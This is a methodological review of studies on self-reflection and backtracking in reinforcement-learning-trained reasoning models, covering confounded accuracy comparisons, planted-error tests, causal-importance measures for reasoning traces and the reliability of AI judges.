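These results also don't settle how reinforcement learning affected reflective words in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the study's training runs used models of at most 32 billion parameters and only English maths problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write "wait" before reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero may resemble OLMo-3 more closely than it resembles the Qwen2.5 runs. If so, training increased the use of a word the model already produced. Confirming this would require measuring how often DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait", and that rate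 doesn't appear in the studies discussed here.

### A level average that hides a change

In most of the examples so far, counts rise without better reasoning, but a count can also stay flat while something important changes. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the branch of physics that describes particles and fields. The model had to write each answer as a short computer program, which the researchers tested automatically. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned this model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, so it backtracked often from the start, and the study can't show whether reinforcement learning introduces backtracking.

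The researchers sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 problems before and after reinforcement learning. To count backtracking, they searched for 13 patterns that clearly signal a correction, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake". They left out "hmm" and "actually", which don't necessarily signal a reversal, and validated the patterns by inspecting more than 400 traces.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
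|---|---|---|
| Backtracks per trace, all attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Backtracks per trace, correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 |
| Backtracks per trace, incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Tokens per trace, all attempts | 7,148 | 7,136 |
| Tokens per trace, correct attempts | 3,594 | 5,399 |

After training, the model backtracked much more when it succeeded and somewhat less when it failed, although the overall averages for response length and backtracking showed no effect. Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve and reduced futile loops of self-correction.

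They don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that training also changed which attempts were correct. The averages in the table imply that the share of correct attempts rose from about 39% to 54%. The newly solved problems were presumably harder than those the model could already solve. Harder problems tend to involve more backtracking, so adding them to the correct group raises that group's average.

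Take one easy problem on which the model always backtracks 10 times and one hard problem on which it always backtracks 40 times. It makes 100 attempts at each, before and after training. Training leaves the amount of backtracking on each problem exactly as it was and only raises the number of correct attempts at the hard one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts at the easy problem | 70 | 70 |
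| Correct attempts at the hard problem | 10 | 40 |
| Average backtracks, all attempts | 25 | 25 |
| Average backtracks, correct attempts | 13.8 | 20.9 |
| Average backtracks, incorrect attempts | 32.5 | 30.0 |

These invented figures are surprisingly close to the real ones, even though the hypothetical model only became better at the hard problem and did not move any of its backtracking. The real model may have both improved at the hard problem and moved some of its backtracking.

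Comparing attempts at the same problem would help separate the two explanations. If the trained model backtracks more than the original in its correct attempts at a given problem, a change in the mix of problems can't be the reason. 100 attempts per problem should provide enough data for this comparison on every problem that both versions sometimes solve.

Woodward and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on a larger model's traces instead of using reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's traces grew to 8,361 tokens on average, while backtracking fell to 14.4 per trace. Its accuracy on the easier set of test problems rose from 39.4% to 58.4%, compared with 54.1% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model therefore reasoned more than the original if reasoning is measured by length, but less if it is measured by backtracking.

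## Whether written reflection helps reach the answer

To tell whether a second look helps, researchers need to know how the same attempt would have ended without it. Counting second looks doesn't show this, even when right and wrong answers are counted separately. Most studies compare traces that contain a second look with traces that don't, which can be very misleading.

### A million traces from small models

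The largest comparison of this kind is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, from January 2026. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B in three separate runs, one each on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to let one car out. They collected eight answers to each of 500 maths problems, 130 clues and 500 boards at each of 20 checkpoints and four temperatures, for a total of 723,200 traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, which they trained only on maths, produced another 320,000.

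GPT-4o was the AI judge that identified reasoning shifts. On a validation set of 20 traces, it agreed well with the majority of the human volunteers (a kappa of 0.79). The volunteers agreed less with one another (an average kappa of 0.42), so it is often debatable whether a trace contains a change of approach.

Reasoning shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common during training. Formal "Aha!" events, which also require earlier failure and a gain in accuracy, appeared in 1.79% of samples. In a search for the best thresholds on maths problems, they made up between 0.05% and 0.57% of problem-checkpoint pairs.

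The paper's examples suggest that even these events are often unimpressive. Each of the five maths examples has eight traces, and the only trace with a shift was also the only one the program marked correct. In one example, the model calculates an angle of −40°, notes that an angle should be positive, and answers 40. Two others end in wrong answers as printed, one giving −1/27 where the correct answer is 27 and the other −1/8 where it is 1/8. Either the program accepted wrong answers or the paper misprints them.

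Training raised the small model's accuracy only modestly, from 31% to 35% on maths and from 7.7% to 10.0% on crosswords, and left it at practically zero on Rush Hour. The maths prompt also included an instruction to use no more than 750 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 more than quadrupled while its responses grew to thousands of tokens, so findings from these short traces may not apply well to that kind of run.

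### How pooling the puzzles distorts the gap

The study's headline result is that the small model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. This makes changing approach look disastrous, but the three puzzles are very different:

| Puzzle | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 320,000 | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
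| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The model almost never solved Rush Hour, whether or not the trace contained a shift. Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one, so the traces with a shift would have a much lower average accuracy even if shifts had no effect.

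If, within each puzzle, traces with a shift were exactly as accurate as traces without one, the pooled accuracy would still be 5.2% with a shift and 16.4% without. So about 11 points of the observed 14-point gap would appear even if changing approach had no effect.

The gap remains when the puzzles are separated out. In maths it is 18 points, which is wider than the pooled gap, but the ratio is much smaller, with traces without a shift 2.3 times as accurate as those with one, compared with 6.4 times in the pooled figures.

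On crosswords, by contrast, traces with a shift were twice as accurate as those without one. But one of the test clues, "Shoe liner at home on fish", also appears in the prompt as a worked example. The example contains a rejected first attempt, followed by the words "we must rethink" and the answer, INSOLE. In a trace that the paper presents as an "Aha!" moment, the model repeats the solution from the prompt almost word for word.

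This one clue may explain much of the advantage. At temperature 0, only about 197 crossword traces contained a shift, and each clue supplied 160 traces. Shifted traces were 28 points more accurate at that temperature, but the advantage shrank to 0.3 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same clue.

### Hard problems and failing attempts

A model may also change its approach more often on harder maths problems. Suppose it attempts an easy problem and a hard one 1,000 times each, solving the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. It changes approach in 20 attempts at the easy problem and 100 at the hard one, and doing so has no effect on its chances of success. We would expect it to be right in 26 of the 120 attempts where it changes approach, or 22%, and in 46% of the rest.

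When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, using a regression with a separate term for each problem, the gap in maths fell from 18 points to about 8, so more than half of the gap came from which problems the shifts occurred on.

The models' second attempts at the same questions, made in a later part of the study, are further evidence of this. At temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B got 65% of its second attempts right if its first attempt contained no shift, but 45% if it contained one. A shift evidently tends to mark a problem that is hard for the model.

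The remaining 8 points still don't show that shifts do harm, because two attempts at the same problem can go very differently. A model may write "wait" because it has just derived a contradiction, while an attempt that goes smoothly never gives it a reason to. Here are 100 invented attempts at one problem:

| Course of the attempt | Attempts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 60 | 60 |
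| Trouble, and the model changes approach | 20 | 6 |
| Trouble, and the model carries on | 20 | 2 |

Changing approach tripled the model's chance of success once it was in trouble. Yet attempts in which it changed approach are right only 30% of the time, compared with 78% (62 of 80) for the others. This 48-point gap is therefore misleading as evidence that the model should never change its approach. Holding the problem fixed doesn't correct the comparison, because all 100 attempts are already at the same problem.

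D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro partly addressed this by measuring the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Among the 20% of maths traces with the highest average entropy, the raw gap was 7 points, compared with 23 points among the rest. In the high-entropy group, the regression showed no clear positive or negative effect of shifts. But average entropy includes everything the model wrote after the shift, so it doesn't measure how badly the attempt was going beforehand.

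The paper concludes that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference rather than a mechanism for self-correction. The data fit the first claim quite well, but they don't establish the second, because a change of approach can be both a sign of a problem and a way to fix it.

### Two shift rates for DeepSeek-R1

To check whether the result was limited to their own small models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, the main text gives shift rates between 0.00% and 0.25%, but the appendix table it refers to gives rates between 4.70% and 5.17%.

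The table is probably right, because its counts, such as 188 shifts in 4,000 traces, match its percentages. A summary table in the main text also gives 4.96%, which is the average of the appendix figures for the four temperatures used elsewhere in the study. The lower range may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis.

Even 5% may be far too low for DeepSeek-R1 in ordinary use. The program passed at most the first 4,096 characters of each trace (roughly 1,000 tokens) to GPT-4o, which therefore could not detect a change of approach after that point. DeepSeek-R1 also solved little more than half of the problems in this test, whereas a much smaller model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's text scored 89.5% on the same benchmark when Kou and colleagues tested it. The prompt or the grading must have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score substantially, so these traces are a poor guide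 to how often it changes approach.

### Asking the model to reconsider

An experiment can avoid these problems, because the researcher decides when the model reconsiders. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had each model answer a question, then queried it again under the same settings, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

| Model and task | First attempt | With the added sentence | Change in points |
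|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 40.6% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 61.1% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 40.0% | −4.2 |

In 320,000 pairs of maths attempts, the small model went from wrong to right 50,574 times and from right to wrong 23,500 times. If the second attempt had been just a new draw from the same model, the two numbers should have been about equal.

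But the added sentence may not have caused the improvement. The study reports no control in which the model made a second attempt without it, or with a neutral sentence such as "Let's continue". If the model could see its first attempt, it had more room to finish a calculation, which matters when the limit is 750 tokens. It could also have corrected an answer that the program rejected for its format. The researchers tried three other wordings, but each also told the model to reconsider.

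They also report that the gain in maths was 15.4 points after a high-entropy first attempt, compared with 5.8 after other first attempts. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, which would occur without any instruction. A first attempt may have high entropy because the sampling happened to produce poor reasoning, and a fresh attempt would usually go better.

Llama's result is harder to explain away, because the instruction made its answers worse. They changed from right to wrong 36,439 times and from wrong to right only 27,106 times. A prompted second look can therefore help one model and hurt another. Neither result shows the effect of spontaneous second looks, since a model may start one at quite different moments from those a researcher would choose.

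The opposite experiment prevents models from writing reflective words. Kou and colleagues cite work in which suppressing these words reduced the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning only slightly. This suggests that the words themselves aren't indispensable. Checking may still be useful, because a model can check its work without them.

### Stopping at the first answer

Another approach ignores the wording and looks at the answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. A language model marked every line where a trace reached a possible final answer. Human readers checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The study counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

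More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged or restated a correct answer in another form. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points, while the benefit from later reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. In these runs, reinforcement learning improved what came before the first answer and left later reflection about as useful as before. Developers had already fine-tuned both models on reasoning traces, so this isn't evidence about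 zero-RL.

The 2% figure can understate how useful reflection is. If a model's first answer is right and it checks that answer five times, all five checks will confirm it unless one changes it to a wrong answer. A better measure is the chance that the next answer is right when the current one is wrong. For small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on reasoning traces, this chance was still only about 4–6%. It did not improve when they trained the models on more examples of successful correction.

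The definition also excludes any reflection before the first answer. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake on line 3, notices it on line 5, fixes it, and reaches the right answer on line 20, the correction counts as part of a successful first try. The results therefore cover only the rechecking of finished answers, and a model could do a great deal of useful self-correction that these figures don't measure.

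For finished answers, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a possible answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped | Tokens saved | Share of errors that continuing prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49% | 54% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 37% | 30% |
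| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 29% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28% | 14% |

On average, stopping early reduced accuracy by 3.8 points and token use by 30%. Kang and colleagues call this a modest loss, which is fair if the aim is to save computing time. But on MATH-500, the stopped model made more than twice as many errors, 5.6% instead of 2.6%. (The last column compares error rates in this way.) Anyone relying on the answers might well think avoiding those errors is worth the extra tokens.

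Some of the loss may come from the detector, which could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer and stop the model too soon. Still, this experiment provides much better evidence than comparing traces that happen to contain reflection with traces that don't. The researchers decided when to stop the model, so its difficulties with a problem can't explain the difference.

### Planting an error

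A model's reflection would be useful if it responded to mistakes. The planted-error test by Kou and colleagues measures this. OLMo-3 continued two copies of the same partial solution, one of them with an arithmetic error, and the researchers compared how often it soon wrote "wait":

| | After an error | After correct steps | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
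| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Then

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

c = −½ × [z(rate after an error) + z(rate after correct steps)]

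For the trained model, z(0.737) is 0.63 and z(0.254) is −0.66, so d′ is 1.29 and c is about 0.01. A model that wrote "wait" equally often for errors and correct steps would have a d′ of zero, whatever its overall rate. Training raised d′, so the model's use of the word distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. Training also lowered c, so the model wrote the word more readily in general.

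This is the best evidence so far that "wait" has a function in a model trained by zero-RL. The two copies come from the same problem and differ only in the planted error, so the error, rather than the problem's difficulty, must make the word more likely. The result also supports the explanation for the accuracy gap in the earlier study, that a model may write "wait" because its attempt is already failing. If models react to errors this way, traces containing the word should be less accurate, even if the word leads to some successful repairs.

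Before the experiment, the researchers had wrongly predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, much as "literally" has lost much of its meaning in everyday speech. When they counted any reflective marker instead of "wait" alone, d′ also rose, from 0.57 to 1.09.

A single "wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten contained an error, only about 21% of the base model's uses of the word, and about 24% of the trained model's, would follow an error.

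The test covers only arithmetic errors, and a model may detect a planted error more easily than a flaw in its own strategy. The zero-RL checkpoints come from a single training run. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so reinforcement learning doesn't always improve detection.

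The test also measures only whether the model writes "wait" after an error, not whether it then corrects the error. A model might write "wait" and then repeat the error or make a worse one. A natural extension would be to run each continuation to the end twice, once as usual and once with "wait" and similar openers blocked. If blocking them lowered accuracy after a planted error, that would suggest that writing them helps the model correct the error.

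### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Reflection can't help a model that has settled on its answer before it starts writing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this with two measures. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts a trace off after every token and forces the model to answer at once:

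CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability the model gives its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the probability of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at some point in the trace. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence before the jump is 0.53, so CIR depends on when the jump comes:

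| When the answer becomes likely | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before the trace begins | 0 |
| A tenth of the way through | 0.05 |
| Halfway through | 0.27 |
| Nine tenths of the way through | 0.48 |

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes every occurrence of the final answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then reads what is left and tries to answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the trace is a vague plan, GPT-4o-mini will need the question, so its two answers will usually differ.

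Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 puzzle tasks from ReasoningGym. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Values that started low rarely rose. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, the traces became general plans without intermediate results, even as accuracy rose. On a geometry task, the model increasingly wrote out slopes and line equations, and both measures rose.

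A model can also have a low CIR when it needs written reasoning to reach the answer. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it would score only 0.05, even if it needed every word of that first tenth. Confirmatory reflection, which Kang and colleagues found to be very common, therefore lowers CIR.

Yu and colleagues have a good answer to this objection, at least for their own tasks. They also trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning, or better. The trace was therefore unnecessary on those tasks, and reinforcement learning had improved the answers in some other way.

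CIR and SR reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but tended to fall on tasks with smaller gains. One plausible explanation is that some tasks can't be solved without working through the steps, so a model that learns to solve them has to learn to use its trace.

The researchers also found that both measures rose when they fine-tuned the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning, or when they added CIR and SR to the reward. Adding them to the reward kept accuracy about the same. A model could perhaps earn some of the CIR reward by delaying its answer as long as possible, so a higher score after training with this reward is weaker evidence than the same score without it.

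Neither measure establishes that the reasoning is valid. SR is 1 if the second reader gives the same wrong answer twice, and a model can depend heavily on a false step. An AI judge can check the steps, as in CoT-Pass@K, but even a flawless derivation may have played no part in producing the answer. Showing that a model reasoned its way to an answer requires evidence that the steps are valid and that the answer depended on them.

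### The case for written reflection

A fair objection to the evidence against reflection is that much of it comes from models unlike the ones that made reflection famous. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied small models with very short traces, and Yu and colleagues chose puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter model could already sometimes solve. Cutting off reflection measurably hurt performance when the problems were harder and the traces longer, as in the tests of Qwen3-8B.

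They can also point to a 2026 study, cited by Kou and colleagues, that used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The study found that turning points in the text coincided with changes in the model's apparent beliefs. If so, at least some written second thoughts reflect real changes inside the model. But Kou and colleagues also cite work that found many reasoning steps to be decorative, and both findings could easily be true of different steps in the same trace.

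Written reflection may also be useful training material, even if it rarely corrects an answer. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned models on each set with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that models learn more from a trace that solves a problem in several ways than from one that solves it once. If so, DeepSeek-V3-Base could have benefited from the reflective text in its training data without learning to correct itself.

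Yu and colleagues found that traces came to matter more on tasks with large gains. This is the most encouraging result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose by about 55 points. But applying it to DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large extrapolation, because it comes from a small model and a set of puzzles. Since DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are both public, researchers could check it directly by cutting off the two models' traces at the same relative points on the same problems.

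## Combining reading and measurement

Cutting DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces short would show how much its answers depend on them, but not which behaviours in the traces help, how common those behaviours are, or whether the base model already had them. To answer these questions, researchers have to read traces to notice and define a behaviour, then count how often it occurs. They also have to read again after counting, because a program or an AI judge may have counted something other than the behaviour they defined.

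A sensible order of work is:

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Read a random draw of traces from the base model and several checkpoints | The team counts only the behaviours it expected |
| 2. Write the codebook | Each reader means something different by "checking" |
| 3. Write down predictions | The team can fit a story to any result |
| 4. Label all the traces with a rule or an AI judge | The sample is too small to reveal a change |
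| 5. Check some labels against blind human ones at every checkpoint | A change in the judge's errors looks like a change in the model |
| 6. Compare with the base model | An old behaviour looks new |
| 7. Relate the behaviour to accuracy problem by problem | Hard problems make a useful behaviour look harmful |
| 8. Intervene | A symptom looks like a cause |
| 9. Reread the cases where label and outcome disagree | Mistakes in the codebook go unnoticed |

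A team can stop after step 6 if it claims only that training made a behaviour more common. It needs to complete all nine steps to claim that the behaviour made the model better at solving problems.

### Codebooks and predictions

A codebook for human readers can also serve as the prompt for an AI judge. The judge prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) is a good example because it states what each category excludes. The judge gives every step in a trace exactly one label. Comparing a computed result with a known condition counts as verification. If the check fails and the model changes course, the change counts as backtracking, but moving on to the next calculation does not. A step that only restates an earlier result is labeled "other", which would settle the disagreement over whether "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3" is a check.

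*AALC* (2025), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, uses a much less neutral prompt, in which the judge must "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and look for good behaviours that aren't on the list. A judge with these instructions will probably report more good behaviours, whether or not they are there. Such a prompt could be useful for collecting passages for people to read, but not for estimating how often the behaviours occur.

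Predictions should be specific enough to fail. For example, a team might predict that the share of traces with a genuine recheck will at least double between the base model and the final checkpoint on 500 named problems, and that blocking rechecks will lower accuracy by at least two points. Kou and colleagues registered six main hypotheses before their main run on "wait". Three failed, the evidence did not support a fourth, and they never ran the tests of the other two. One failed prediction was that "wait" would lose its connection with errors. Without a written record, they could easily have presented the opposite result as what they had expected. They also dropped their planned order of significance tests, but they report this, so readers can take it into account.

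### The four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues

Many studies that use AI judges have borrowed their categories from a paper of March 2025. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown for 250 steps with the same recipe. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. GPT-4o-mini labelled four behaviours in their outputs:

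| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks an intermediate result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach after finding an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate target | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Works from the goal back to the starting numbers | "To reach the target of 75, we need..." |

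Qwen's improvement coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues also labelled outputs from the untrained models, and found that Qwen's base model already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama's, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So, as with OLMo-3 and "wait", training increased behaviours that the model already had.

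This comparison depends on GPT-4o-mini labelling Qwen's and Llama's text equally well. It would also be easy to misread late in training. Qwen had earlier commented on its attempts, with lines such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment until it reached the target. A judge that looks for checks in words would find less verification, although Qwen was still rejecting wrong answers and scoring better than before.

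Other researchers have changed the list and the way they count:

| Study | Categories | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| *Critique-GRPO* (2025) | Six, including summarising progress | Each behaviour at most once per response |
| *AALC* | Enumeration replaces backward chaining | The whole chain of reasoning |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | The four, plus forward reasoning and "other" | One label per step |

Because the units differ, readers can't compare rates of "verification" from two papers without looking up how each team counted.

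### Full criteria and reflective words in AhaPro

An AI judge that follows a detailed codebook should do better than a search for words like "wait", and Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much better in *AhaPro*. They collected 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase, and ran eleven finished models on them. They chose rebuses because people usually solve them by giving up a first interpretation. In a pilot with about 120 traces per task, they found 63 genuine changes of interpretation on rebuses, 38 on AIME 2024 problems and only 3 on MATH-500, the benchmark that most studies of reflection use.

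Guo and colleagues divide each trace into units and record three things after each one: the candidate answers, the evidence the model is using, and how well the two fit. They first collect every possible "Aha" moment, including all reflective phrases. A candidate counts as a substantive event only if it meets four criteria:

1. The model already had an interpretation.
2. Something identifiable triggered the change.
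3. The answer, the evidence or the fit between them changed in substance.
4. The model based the change on evidence in the puzzle.

One puzzle shows a large E with M and A inside it. A model first reads this as something like "man-in-the-moon", then writes "No, let us sound it out carefully", reads the picture as M and A in E, and gets "Maine". In the next unit, it writes "Let us reconsider" but repeats the same answer for the same reason. A search for reflective phrases would have counted both, although only the first is a substantive event.

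The team compared several methods on 110 traces containing 62 effective revisions that people had confirmed:

| Method | Events flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full criteria | 60 | 49 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Without the candidate answer | 59 | 45 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Without the evidence | 53 | 36 | 67.9% | 58.1% | 62.6% |
| Without the fit between them | 44 | 34 | 77.3% | 54.8% | 64.2% |
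| Reflective cues only | 85 | 48 | 56.5% | 77.4% | 65.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged events that are real, recall is the share of real events that the method flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The full criteria find only one more real event than the reflective cues, so nearly all of their advantage comes from producing 11 false alarms instead of 37. An incomplete codebook may be no better than a word search, since leaving out either the evidence or the fit lowers F1 slightly below that of the cues.

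The total from the full criteria is nearly right, at 60 events compared with 62, but only because 11 false alarms nearly cancel 13 misses. They might not cancel on another set of traces. If a model's style changed during training so that false alarms became more common and misses rarer, the total would rise even if the number of real events stayed the same. Guo and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show how stable the errors are from one checkpoint to the next.

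### A judge that reversed the trend

The best evidence on stability comes from Kou and colleagues' audit of 60 sentences. They tested whether reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 revise its work more often. A revision means changing a stated value, contradicting an earlier statement or restarting a derivation. Revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences during zero-RL, according to their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

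A panel of ten people with doctoral-level training then labelled 60 sentences without seeing any suggested answers. Some sentences came from the base model and some from a late checkpoint, which the paper's main text describes as the last one and its appendix as step 1,900. The team had deliberately included enough sentences with reflective words, so it weighted the results to represent all sentences:

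| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint | Agreement with the panel (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

According to the panel, revisions became much more common, but the main judge's labels showed them becoming half as common. The judge's overall agreement with the panel would still have looked acceptable in most papers and was not much lower than that of gpt-oss-20b, which got the trend right.

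A judge with constant error rates could not have done this if it was any better than chance. Let p be the true rate of revisions, s the share of real revisions that the judge flags, and f the share of other sentences that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

A judge that is better than chance flags real revisions more often than other sentences, so s − f is positive and the reported rate rises whenever p does. Errors of this kind make a change look smaller but can't reverse its direction. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 at both checkpoints, the panel's rise from 1.3% to 15.9% would appear as a rise from 10.9% to 21.1%, so a twelvefold increase would look like a doubling.

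If the judge's error rates were the same at both checkpoints, s − f would have to be (12.9 − 26.0) ÷ (15.9 − 1.3), or −0.90, to produce the reversal. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, would then have flagged ordinary sentences far more often than revisions, which is incompatible with a kappa of 0.64. Its error rates must therefore have changed. To reach 26.0% for the base model, it must have flagged at least 25% of ordinary sentences, even if it caught every real revision. At the late checkpoint, it can't have flagged more than about 15% of them, even if it missed every real revision.

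The audit is small, so the panel's 15.9% has a wide 95% interval, from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel members also chose each sentence's label through discussion, so the audit doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently. The direction of the real trend is fairly clear, but its size is not. Measures of a judge's quality are just as uncertain at this scale. In another audit of about 60 sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's kappa was only 0.19, partly because revisions were rare in the sample.

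Before the audit, Kou and colleagues had decided to remove the judge's results on revisions from the main text if the human labels did not support them. After the audit, they moved these results to the appendix. Without it, they could have published the finding that reinforcement learning makes OLMo-3 revise its work less.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro took sensible precautions when using GPT-4o as a judge, such as shuffling the traces, using several versions of the prompt, and recording "no shift" when the judge's answer was invalid or unsure. The judge's answers agreed well across prompts, with a kappa of about 0.73. But checking this agreement would not have caught the problem, because a judge can make the same mistake with every prompt. Recording doubtful cases as "no shift" also lowers the measured rate of shifts, and it can distort a trend if doubtful cases are more common at some checkpoints.

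### Correcting the judge's rates

Researchers can correct a judge's rate by having people read a random sample of the traces it flagged and another of those it didn't. Suppose a judge looks for genuine rechecks in thousands of traces from a base model and from the same model after training, and people read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces at each point:

| | Before training | After training |
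|---|---|---|
| Traces the judge flags | 8% | 20% |
| Real rechecks among 100 flagged traces | 30 | 70 |
| Real rechecks among 100 unflagged traces | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected rate | 3.3% | 15.6% |

The corrected rate adds up the real cases in both groups:

before: 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.024 + 0.009 = 3.3%

after: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.140 + 0.016 = 15.6%

The judge's figures suggest that rechecks became two and a half times as common after training, but the corrected figures show that they became almost five times as common. The judge understated the change here because most of what it flagged before training was not a recheck.

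Each checkpoint needs its own sample. If the team had read only the trained model's traces and applied the results to the base model, it would have estimated the base model's rate as 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.02, or 7.4%, more than twice the correct figure.

Before training, the unflagged traces contribute 86% of the variance in the corrected rate, and the flagged ones 14%. The readers found one real recheck among the 100 unflagged traces they read, and that single trace represents 1% of a group that contains 92% of all traces. If they had found none, the corrected rate would have been 2.4%, and if they had found three, it would have been 5.2%. The Wilson interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, which by itself allows a corrected rate from about 2.6% to 7.4%.

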